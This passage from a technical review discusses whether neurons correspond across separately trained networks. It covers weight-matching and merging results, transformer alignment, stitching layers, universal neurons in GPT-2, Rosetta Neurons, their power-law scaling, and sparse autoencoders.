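At standard width, VGG16 and ResNet20 still had clear barriers on CIFAR-10 after weight matching. The barriers shrank as the networks grew wider, and reached zero for the widest ResNet20. On ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier by 67% but did not remove it. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu showed that for networks with one hidden layer, the barrier after reordering follows a double-descent curve as width increases, rather than falling steadily.

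Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledged that, where their method failed on narrow networks, the search may have missed a good reordering or the networks may differ by more than a reordering. They leaned towards the second explanation, in which a broader linear relationship connects the networks' activations and becomes a reordering only in the limit of infinite width. They also built networks by hand that perform well but that no reordering can connect without a barrier, so any general success must depend on which solutions training tends to find. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports that a notable barrier remains between convolutional networks after reordering, and that training with large learning rates seems to reach a diverse set of solutions.

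### Repairing shrunken activations

Some of the remaining barrier comes from the averaging itself. Suppose two paired neurons have totals X₁ and X₂ with the same variance and a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{X_1 + X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{1 + r}{2}\,\text{Var}(X_1)$$

*REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) reports that aligned neurons typically correlate at only about 0.4, so averaging a pair leaves 70% of the original variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but if each of ten layers lost another 30%, less than 3% would remain. In merged VGG and ResNet50 networks, the variance in the last layers was less than a tenth of its original value. Neurons there gave almost the same output for every input, so the network could hardly tell inputs apart.

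The remedy rescales and shifts each neuron in the merged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of the corresponding values in the two original networks. In the first layer, with r = 0.4, this means multiplying by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. For deeper layers, Jordan and colleagues measured the correction by running about 5,000 training examples through the merged network. The table gives the midpoint's accuracy in percent.

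| Network | Dataset | Aligned | Aligned and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet20, 8 times standard width, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet20, 8 times standard width, layer normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | below 1 | 41.1 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet50, double width | ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

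The original ResNet18 networks had an accuracy of 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so merging lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, the barrier after repair was still 20.1 points for ResNet50 and 12.9 points for the double-width version.

The two rows for ResNet20 also explain why earlier results conflicted. Ainsworth and colleagues had used layer normalisation, but most ResNets use batch normalisation, and earlier researchers had not managed to merge those without a large loss of accuracy. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, which limits the shrinkage. Batch normalisation applies fixed factors once training is over, so the shrinkage accumulates.

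Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that the repair does more than reorder neurons. But it changes only each neuron's scale and offset, without mixing neurons, so the pairing still determines which weights get averaged.

### What a low barrier implies about neurons

A correlation of 0.4 means one neuron accounts for only 16% of its partner's variance. Two networks can therefore merge with almost no increase in loss even though a typical matched pair of neurons has little in common. A low barrier supports the reordering as a whole but does not show that each neuron has a close match.

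Merging two networks can produce one that performs better than both, which would be impossible if the paired neurons were exact copies. Jordan and colleagues trained one network mostly on the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and another mostly on the last 50. Many of the merged networks had a lower test loss on all 100 classes than either original.

Two very wide networks may have a low barrier between them even if none of their neurons match. As an extreme example, suppose two networks each have one hidden layer of four neurons and no added constants. Network A uses only its first two neurons, network B uses only its last two, and all weights to and from the unused neurons are zero. Averaging halves the incoming and outgoing weights of every used neuron, so the merged network outputs a quarter of A's output plus a quarter of B's. It ranks the classes exactly as an *ensemble* would, which runs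 both networks and averages their outputs, even though each used neuron was paired with an unused one. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes recent findings consistent with this example. Increasingly wide networks tend to merge well without any alignment, because each network's weights act mostly along directions that the other does not use. This makes the success of wide networks in Git Re-Basin weaker evidence for shared neurons than it first appears.

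According to an analysis summarised in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), weight matching lowers the barrier by aligning the dominant singular vectors of the weight matrices, which are the directions a layer amplifies most. Each of these directions can involve many neurons, so a reordering that aligns them could merge two networks well while pairing many neurons badly.

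If a neuron in network A truly corresponds to one in B, and that one to a neuron in C, then A's neuron should also correspond to C's. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that earlier evidence supported only a weaker claim, in which a network may need a different reordering for each partner. In its experiments with three networks, the barriers fell as width increased, so a single consistent reordering may be possible in wide networks.

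### Extending the test to transformers

Reordering alone is not enough to align transformers, because their parts can be changed in different ways without altering the network's output. MLP neurons can only be reordered (and in some designs rescaled), and attention heads can be reordered as whole units. The residual stream can be rotated freely once the normalisation steps are in a suitable form, provided every layer that reads from or writes to it is adjusted to match.

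In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) extended weight matching to all of these changes. They then refined the result by *learned matching*, which adjusts the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. They tested small vision transformers and a six-layer GPT-2-style language model. The table gives the loss barriers.

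| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Only the rotations brought the barrier to zero. Learned matching changed almost only the rotation of the residual stream and left the pairing of MLP neurons and attention heads essentially as weight matching had set it.

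Weight matching did much worse on large pretrained models. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) used publicly available vision transformers and Pythia, a family of language models. Their method, *dual learned matching*, adjusts both models instead of fitting one to the other. It also allows changes inside each attention head that preserve the head's function.

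| Method | Large vision transformer | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Pythia, 410 million | Pythia, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.48 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The large vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy stayed above 69% all along the line. The barrier was also low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, but much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights or the course of training may explain the difference.

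These results give little support to the pairing of MLP neurons. Li and Shen kept the pairs from weight matching fixed, and those pairs had barely lowered the barrier. When they let the pairs change during learned matching, none changed. The pairs may already have been good, but Li and Shen also found such discrete choices hard to optimise, so the search may have been stuck. A rotation, by contrast, has a great deal of freedom, with 130,816 adjustable numbers in the six-layer language model, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. Pairing the MLP neurons at random and then training the rotations in the same way would show how much the pairing contributes.

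### Recovering a known shuffle is a different task

Some papers test alignment methods by shuffling the neurons of one network and using the method to restore the original order. The correct matching is known because every neuron has an exact counterpart with identical weights, so researchers can measure the share of neurons that a method puts back in place.

Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, shuffled the neurons in a five-layer perceptron, VGG11 and ResNet18. Both weight matching and their own spectral method restored 100% of the neurons in all three networks. The perceptron had random, untrained weights, so a perfect score does not require the neurons to have learned anything. Because the inputs have a fixed order, each first-layer neuron can be recognised by its incoming weights. Once a layer is in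 order, it helps to identify the neurons in the next.

Horioka and colleagues tested weight matching on neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene in their weights and produce images of it from any viewpoint. Weight matching again undid every shuffle of a single network. Two networks trained on the same scene from different starting weights have no original order to restore, so the researchers could judge the alignment only by the images produced at the midpoint between the two networks' weights. The table gives image quality in decibels, where higher is better.

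| Method | Quality at the midpoint |
|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.2 |
| Weight matching | 11.1 |
| Spectral method | 14.4 |
| Activation matching | 16.2 |

The spectral method uses the same score table as weight matching but delays the final choice of pairs. Horioka and colleagues argue that ordinary weight matching commits to pairs too early, so mistakes in one layer spread to others. The spectral method works from the input layer to the output layer and computes the best assignment for each layer. It then blends this assignment with a version of the score table whose singular values are closer to equal, so that strong directions dominate less. Over three rounds, the share of the blended-in scores falls to zero, leaving only definite pairs. A final pass of weight matching raises the quality only slightly, from 14.2 to 14.4 decibels.

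Activation matching did better still, though it needs input data. A better midpoint doesn't prove that the pairs are correct, and none of these scores measures how many neurons have a genuine counterpart. A perfect score on shuffled copies shows that a method can find exact counterparts when they exist, but gives no reason to expect them in separately trained networks.

### Joining two networks with a stitching layer

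Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Let f_A be the layers of network A up to some point, and let g_B be the layers of network B after the same point. A stitching layer with a matrix M and a list of constants c connects them:

$$\text{output} = g_B\big(M f_A(x) + c\big)$$

Only M and c are adjustable. Such a layer is *affine*, meaning it takes weighted sums and adds constants. Csiszárik and colleagues joined convolutional networks of the same design through single affine layers, usually with little loss of accuracy.

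This is good evidence that the two layers carry much of the same usable information, but no evidence that their neurons match, because M can be *dense*, with every neuron in A contributing to every input of B's later layers. In the first invented example, neurons A2 and A3 have no close partner in B, yet a stitching layer could join the networks perfectly because B1 and B2 are weighted sums of A2 and A3.

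A dense stitching layer can cancel any rotation of network A's activations, so the best accuracy it can reach does not depend on the direction of the neuron axes. The test can provide evidence about individual neurons if the layer is only allowed to reorder and rescale them. Godfrey and colleagues found that layers restricted this way still worked fairly well, which supports a partial match between neurons.

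Networks that can be joined may still differ in function. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained five perceptrons on MNIST and used rotations to fit each network's final classifier to the activations of the others. They averaged the transferred classifier's scores for each digit and compared this pattern with patterns from a separate set of images. After subtracting the part shared by all classifiers on a given network, they correctly identified the classifier's source network from the patterns in all 20 combinations.

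## Neurons that recur across language and vision models

Merging and stitching evaluate an alignment as a whole, so they do not identify which neurons have close counterparts. Gurnee and colleagues searched for such neurons individually in GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. For both the small and medium sizes, they compared five models trained from different random seeds. Models of the same size shared an architecture and training data, which gave close matches the best chance of appearing.

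### Excess correlation in GPT-2

The medium model has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons, or 98,304 neurons. Using 100 million tokens of varied text, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the correlation of each neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four copies, across all layers. For each neuron, they kept the highest correlation from each of the other copies. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running sums of the activations, their squares and the products for each pair of neurons, which are enough to calculate the correlations.

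A neuron's best match can correlate well with it by chance, or because two layers share a subspace without sharing any neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer of the other copies by a matrix of random numbers. This replaces the neurons with random mixtures of the whole layer, much as a random rotation would. The *excess correlation* of neuron i is its best correlation with a real neuron minus its best correlation with a mixture, averaged over the four copies:

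$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_j r_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \tilde{r}_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

Here r is the correlation with neuron j of copy m, and r̃ is the correlation with mixture j. Suppose a neuron's best correlations with the four copies are 0.84, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.82, which average 0.81. If its best correlations with mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56.

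Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron *universal* if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In the medium model, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. In the small model, about 1,530 of the 36,864 neurons (4.16%) did. Pythia-160M, a model from another family with the same number of neurons as the small model, had only about 460 (1.26%).

The cutoff of 0.5 is a convention, since nothing about a neuron changes at that value. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on the small model and found that lowering the cutoff to 0.4 doubled the share of universal neurons, while raising it to 0.6 cut the share by more than half.

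An excess of 0.5 is also a much stricter threshold than the correlation of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used for AlexNet. A neuron with a baseline of 0.25 needs an average correlation of 0.75 to qualify, and one with a baseline above 0.5 cannot qualify even if every other copy contains an exact duplicate of it. The percentages therefore estimate how many neurons have a close counterpart that matches them much better than random mixtures do, rather than how many have any counterpart.

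Neurons with a close match in one copy usually had one in the others too. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's best correlation in the most similar copy with its best correlation in the least similar copy. The difference averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones. Best matches also tended to be at a similar depth, even though the search covered every layer.

### What universal neurons do

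Universal neurons are active less often and have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer. Training with weight decay penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful to the model. A universal neuron's total input before the nonlinearity is usually negative but occasionally very positive, as we would expect of a neuron that responds to only one particular feature. For other neurons, the total input is roughly normally distributed.

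Part of this difference may come from the definition. A random mixture of thousands of neurons is unlikely to reproduce a neuron that is inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, so such neurons should have low baselines and can therefore reach a higher excess correlation. Mixtures can more easily reproduce neurons that follow broad patterns in the text.

To find out what universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test divides the tokens into two groups by whether they fit a description, such as "contains a digit". The description explains a neuron well if the neuron's activations vary much less within the two groups than over all tokens.

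The most common universal neurons respond to a single word or word fragment, and most of these are in the first two layers. Some respond to individual letters, and the researchers found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet. Others respond to the previous token (for example, if it contains a comma), position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals and negation, or subjects such as medicine.

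Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, though very few of these have nearly identical weights. Several may respond to the same word, with some distinguishing the word on its own from the same letters inside a longer word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates may respond to different rare features besides the common one they share, or that the model averages several imperfect detectors to reduce error. Either way, a high correlation may identify the right kind of neuron without identifying a unique counterpart.

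Neurons in different copies of a model can also have the same role without matching individually. Gurnee and colleagues used each neuron's outgoing weights to estimate which tokens it makes more or less likely to come next. *Prediction neurons* raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. *Suppression neurons* lower the probability of such a set. In all five copies of the medium model, prediction neurons became more common after about the halfway point, and suppression neurons became the more common type in the last layers. The roles therefore appear in the same order in each copy, but this doesn't show which individual neurons correspond.

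### Persistence during training and the effect of removal

Nandan and colleagues examined the five small GPT-2 models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. They compared one reference model with each of the other four. The table gives the average percentage of neurons that exceeded each cutoff.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
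| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

At every cutoff, most of the final share was already present at 100,000 steps. But the models had completed a quarter of their training by then, so the table does not show when these neurons first appeared. The shares at 0.5 are somewhat higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found, which may be because the sample of text was smaller or because each pair of models was judged separately instead of averaging over four.

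More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the layers around the first third of the model. The group still changed appreciably. If 80% of the neurons that were universal at 100,000 steps were still universal at 200,000, about a third of the universal neurons at the later checkpoint would be new. Some neurons could have moved slightly across the cutoff without changing what they do.

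To test whether the model relies on universal neurons, Nandan and colleagues *ablated* them, setting their outputs to zero while the model ran. The ablations raised the loss and substantially changed the predicted next-token probabilities. Ablating universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. This fits the finding that many early universal neurons identify individual words, because all the later layers can use that information.

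Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 hardly needs about 95% of its MLP neurons. That is hard to believe, especially because non-universal neurons are active more often, so setting them to zero should disturb the model on more tokens. The description may omit a detail of the control, such as a limit on the number of neurons removed. Until someone clarifies this, the loss after ablating universal neurons is good evidence that they matter, but much weaker evidence that they matter more than other neurons. A fairer control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons, chosen from the same layers and with similar weights and rates of activity.

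Ablation shows whether a model uses a neuron's output. Correlation cannot show this, because two neurons may respond to the same tokens even if later layers do not use one of them. Ablation does not show whether two models use their matching neurons for the same purpose. Testing that would require changing both neurons and comparing the effects on specific predictions.

Gurnee and colleagues intervened more specifically on a neuron in the last layer of the medium model that had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on which tokens the model favoured. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalisation step shrank the differences between the tokens' scores, so the model became less certain while the ranking of the correct token stayed mostly the same. Another neuron, with nearly opposite outgoing weights, made the model more certain. Gurnee and colleagues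 found an even clearer pair with these roles in the small model. This is evidence that neurons in the two models share a function, and it does not depend on their activations being correlated.

### Rosetta Neurons in vision models

The GPT-2 copies differ only in their random seeds, whereas *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for matching neurons across vision models that differ in architecture and training task. It uses eight models, including image classifiers, models trained without labels, a model trained on images with captions, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random numbers. It defines Rosetta Neurons as neurons in different models whose activations correlate positively over many inputs.

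A GAN produces images but does not take them as input, so the researchers recorded its neurons while it generated 1,600 images, then showed those images to another model. Each neuron in these models produces a grid of activations, with one value for each region of the image. The researchers resized the grids to match and correlated the two models' neurons over all images and positions. They kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches, out of all the neurons in its own model.

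Extending the search to several models meant keeping only the GAN neurons that had a match in every one of them. Two neurons that match the same GAN neuron do not necessarily match each other. If each correlates with it at 0.7, the correlation between them could be as low as −0.02.

The researchers also grouped near-duplicate neurons by applying the same matching rule within the GAN, which typically left about 50 groups. Some corresponded to parts of objects, such as noses and hands, and others to contours, shading and colours. To help work out what a matched pair detected, the researchers generated new images that activated it. One pair that might have detected hats turned out to respond to the colour red.

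Correlation still led to some doubtful matches. In one generated image of a dog, two matched neurons responded where the tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible. They may detect the part of a face where tongues tend to appear.

The researchers also used matched neurons to edit images. For example, they emptied a glass of beer in an image by searching for new random inputs to the GAN that lowered a particular neuron's activation. This shows that the activation follows the presence of beer in the image, but not that the neuron produces the beer, because the new inputs changed other neurons too. When the researchers changed activations directly in large GANs, the images contained visible errors.

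### How the number of matches grows with model size

*Rosetta Neurons* left open whether larger models share more neurons. Dravid and colleagues tested this in 2026 on language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion. They used a stricter rule, *mutual nearest neighbours*, which keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's single best match. In the following invented example, neurons 1, 2 and 3 belong to one model and X, Y and Z to the other:

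| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Neurons 1 and X are each other's best match, so the rule keeps them. Neuron 2's best match is also X, but X correlates more strongly with neuron 1, so neuron 2 remains unmatched despite its correlation of 0.85 with X. The rule also keeps neurons 3 and Z, because they are each other's best match, even though their correlation is only 0.12.

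The language models came from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5. Dravid and colleagues paired models of similar size from different families and compared them on about 10 million tokens. Different families can split the same word into different tokens, so the researchers averaged each neuron's activations over the text between token boundaries that both models shared. If one model splits "rewriting" into "re" and "writing" and the other into "rewrit" and "ing", they share only the boundaries at the start and end of the word, so each neuron gets one value for the word, the average of its activations on the two pieces.

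For vision, Dravid and colleagues matched image-recognition models with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *Rosetta Neurons* reports that the method failed on diffusion models, which usually work in many steps. The 2026 study used 50,000 generated images and newer diffusion models that need only one step.

In both language and vision, the number of matches followed a power law:

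$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

R is the number of matches, x is the average number of neurons in the two models, and c depends on the families being compared. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α is below 1, larger models have more matches, but these make up a smaller fraction of their neurons.

The table shows what happens when both models have ten times as many neurons.

| Exponent | Number of matches | Fraction of neurons matched |
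|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as large |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 0.40 times as large |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 0.50 times as large |

With an exponent of 0.6, if two models with 100,000 neurons each had 10,000 matches, two models with 1 million neurons each would have about 40,000. The matched fraction would fall from 10% to 4%. The largest language models in the study have about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the same exponent implies about 10 times as many matches and a matched fraction about one-fifth as large.

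The power laws fit the counts closely, with an R² of about 0.99, but each curve has few points. The Pythia and GPT-2 curve has three pairs of models, and the Pythia and OPT curve has six. Some of the vision curves also switch to a different family of diffusion models at larger sizes, so size is not the only thing that changes. The agreement between many curves is better evidence than the fit of any single one. The pattern also held when Dravid and colleagues counted only neurons in one model that had matches in two other families.

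Changing the procedure had little effect on the exponents. When the researchers paired neurons that were among each other's several best matches, they found more pairs, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1. When they compared two recognition models using generated images instead of real ones, they found about 93% as many matches. About 80% of the matches found with at least one kind of image were found with both.

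In one model family, DINOv3, the number of matches did not rise steadily with model size, although it did in the earlier DINOv2. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some internal activations similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how the model distributes features over its neurons. If so, the growth in matches depends on the training method as well as on size.

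### What the controls rule out

Mutual nearest-neighbour matching could produce many matches from noise alone. Suppose two models have n neurons each, and the correlations between one model's neurons and the other's are independent random numbers. In the n × n table of correlations, each entry has a 1/(2n − 1) chance of being the highest in both its row and its column, which together contain 2n − 1 entries. The table has n² entries, so we would expect about n/2 mutual matches, covering about half the neurons in each model.

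Dravid and colleagues found far fewer in the untrained-network and shuffled-input controls described earlier. The numbers are probably so low because neurons within a model are related to each other, so a few of them become the best match for many neurons in the other model, but each of those few can have only one mutual match.

The number of matches did not grow steadily with size in either control, so the power law depends on training and on both models' responses to the same text or images. The controls don't show whether it also depends on the neuron axes. The randomly mixed layers that Gurnee and colleagues used would be a useful third control. If mixing one model's neurons left nearly as many mutual matches, most of the pairs would reflect a shared subspace, but the pairs would be much stronger evidence that individual neurons correspond if mixing removed most of the matches.

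### Matched neurons become more selective

Dravid and colleagues also found that Rosetta Neurons respond to narrower features in larger models. For language models, they measured how closely each neuron's outgoing weights point toward each token in the vocabulary. They calculated the *excess kurtosis* of these values, which is zero for a normal distribution and high when a few values are extreme. A neuron with high excess kurtosis strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest. Average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, but stayed near zero for the other neurons.

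This measure depends on a neuron's layer, since Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with concentrated effects on the vocabulary are most common in the second half of a model. They compared universal neurons with others in the same layer, whereas Dravid and colleagues averaged over all layers. Rosetta Neurons occur in many layers, and their distribution across layers varies between models. Some of the change in average selectivity could therefore come from changes in which layers contain the matches.

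For vision models, Dravid and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether a neuron's 20 most activating images shared a single feature. In larger models, GPT-5.4 found a shared feature for a larger share of Rosetta Neurons and a smaller share of other neurons. To test these judgements, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 ten new images per neuron, half of which strongly activated the neuron. GPT-5.4 identified which ones did with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its judgements are therefore informative but often wrong about a particular neuron.

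Larger language models also had more Rosetta Neurons for specialised subjects. In larger Pythia models, more of the text that most activated these neurons came from computer code and mathematics. All the Pythia models learned from the same mixture of data, so the shift was not due to the larger ones seeing more code. Randomly chosen neurons without a match showed no such shift.

One Rosetta Neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model responded to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its average activation to pick functions from a collection of code in six programming languages, about 6% of which was JavaScript. About 98% of the selected code was JavaScript. When they instead used an unmatched neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript, the figure was about 9%, little better than random selection. This comparison involves only one neuron of each kind, so it doesn't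 show how selective matched neurons usually are.

### A model of limited neuron capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain both the power law and the growing selectivity by assuming that features compete for a limited number of neurons. Because a network has more features to represent than neurons, some features mostly have their own neuron while others remain in superposition. Features with their own neurons should be easier to match across networks than the rest, which may mix differently in each network.

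Let r be a feature's rank in importance, with 1 the most important, and let its importance be proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. The feature's *isolation*, s_r, is the variance it contributes to the neuron that represents it most cleanly, divided by that neuron's variance from everything else. If s_r is 9, the feature accounts for 90% of the neuron's variance.

The model assumes that a network of N neurons distributes isolation to maximise

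$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where κ is a constant. The logarithm expresses diminishing returns, since making a noisy feature cleaner helps more than further improving one that is already clean. The limit on the total reflects the assumption that a layer's overall variance grows only in proportion to its number of neurons.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that receives any. The value of a small addition is r^(−β)/(1 + s_r), so 1 + s_r must be proportional to r^(−β). This gives

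$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

and zero for less important features. The cutoff rank r₀ depends on the budget and grows roughly as N^(1/β). The number of features above any fixed level of isolation grows at the same rate, so the model's exponent α is 1/β. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4.

The model also links isolation to correlation. If two networks isolate a feature equally well and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, the neurons correlate at s/(1 + s). For an exponent of 0.6, suppose that the cutoff rank in a small network is 100. With about ten times as many neurons, it moves to about 398:

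| Feature's rank | Isolation, small network | Correlation between two small networks | Isolation, large network | Correlation between two large networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.98 | 463 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 0.69 | 31 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

The number of features whose neurons correlate above 0.5 rises roughly fourfold, from about 66 to about 263. Features that already had clean neurons get cleaner ones, so the average selectivity of matched neurons rises. The number of features still in superposition grows at least in proportion to the network's size, so the unmatched neurons remain mixed.

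The model depends on strong assumptions. Both networks must have the same uncorrelated features in the same order of importance, training must come close to the best allocation, and there must always be more features than neurons. Cammarata's objections to superposition, and the evidence that most neurons have one main function, give some reason to doubt the last assumption.

Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately, so the model predicts only that the exponent is below 1, because it assumes β is greater than 1. Its prediction that the gap in selectivity grows is more informative, and the measurements agree with the direction. The model could also be tested numerically. If the number of matches grows as N^0.6, the average isolation of matched neurons should grow as N^0.4, or about 2.5 times for ten times the neurons. Kurtosis and judgements of images are too indirect to test this.

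The researchers also simulated pairs of networks with the predicted levels of isolation, and matching mutual nearest neighbours recovered the expected exponents. This supports using the matching rule to detect isolated features, but it does not test whether trained networks allocate isolation as the model assumes.

### Why the two counts are not comparable

The percentage of universal neurons can't be used to check the percentage of Rosetta Neurons, or vice versa, because a universal neuron must exceed a threshold, while a Rosetta pair has no minimum correlation. The appendix to the 2026 study varies how many nearest neighbours to accept but does not add a minimum. Many Rosetta pairs might therefore fail the test for universal neurons, as neurons 3 and Z in the example would.

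Near-duplicates affect the counts in the opposite direction. If each of two models has four neurons for the same word, all of them may count as universal, because several neurons can share a best match. Under the mutual rule, each neuron can belong to only one pair, so perhaps only one or two of the four will be paired. The comparisons also differ in difficulty, since the GPT-2 copies share their architecture and training data, while the models in the 2026 study come from different families.

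GPT-2 medium has about 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so an exponent of 0.6 would imply about 1.8 times as many matches. Instead, the number of universal neurons fell from about 1,530 in the small model to 1,253 in the medium one. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become rarer in larger models, but they compared only two sizes of GPT-2. GPT-2 small may be unusual, since Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons but less than a third as many universal ones.

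Counting mutual matches separately at several levels of excess correlation would make the two approaches comparable. If the number of pairs above 0.5 also grew with an exponent of about 0.6, larger models would have more neurons with close counterparts. If only the number of weaker pairs grew, the power law would provide little information about neurons that respond almost identically in different models.

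## Whether features mixed within neurons hide a correspondence

Most neurons in GPT-2 have no close counterpart in another copy of the model. One possible explanation is superposition: the copies may learn the same features but spread them over their neurons in different combinations. The features would then match if researchers could separate them. Researchers usually attempt this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active units. If the explanation is right, matching scores should be higher for the autoencoder's units than for the neurons.

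### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer, usually several times as wide as the layer under study. Researchers call its hidden units *latents* and hope that each will stand for a single feature. In the common TopK design, the autoencoder processes a layer's activations x in three steps:

1. The *encoder* gives each latent a score, which is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons plus a constant.
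2. The k highest scores stay as they are, and all the others become zero.
3. The *decoder* multiplies each remaining score by that latent's own list of weights, one per neuron, and adds up the results plus a constant for each neuron.

In symbols,

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt activations x̂ as close as possible to x over many inputs. Because only k latents can be active at once, the autoencoder reconstructs x best when each latent represents a pattern that recurs across inputs. Older designs use a ReLU and an L1 penalty on the latents instead of a fixed k.

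The toy case used earlier to explain superposition shows how this can reveal a match. Network A stores cats, cars and trees in neurons p and q, and network B stores them in r and s. An autoencoder with three latents and k = 1 could separate the features as follows:

| Latent | Score in A | Decoder weights for (p, q) | Score in B | Decoder weights for (r, s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | p − q | (1, 0) | r + s − 1 | (1, 1) |
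| Car | q − p | (0, 1) | r − s | (1, 0) |
| Tree | p + q − 1 | (1, 1) | s − r | (0, 1) |

When a cat is present, A's neurons output (1, 0). The scores are 1, −1 and 0, so only the cat latent stays active, and it rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. Neuron q correlates at only 0.5 with either neuron in B, but every latent in A has a perfect match in B as long as no two features appear together.

Researchers can then correlate and pair latents by the same methods they use for neurons.

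No autoencoder can separate features that affect the neurons in the same way. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) illustrates low matching scores with two networks. Neurons in one combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while neurons in the other combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The best pairs of neurons correlate at only 0.5. But if features 1 and 2 affect only one neuron, and equally, nothing in that network distinguishes them. The mismatch is then a real difference between the networks, and separating features would not remove it.

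### Matching scores before and after separation

Longon and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 64 known features, each absent from about 90% of inputs. They trained pairs of small networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to compress the features and reconstruct them. The networks in each pair differed only in their random seeds, and they learned many of the same features but combined them differently. When the researchers compared how neurons combined the shared features, almost every neuron's best match correlated below 0.5.

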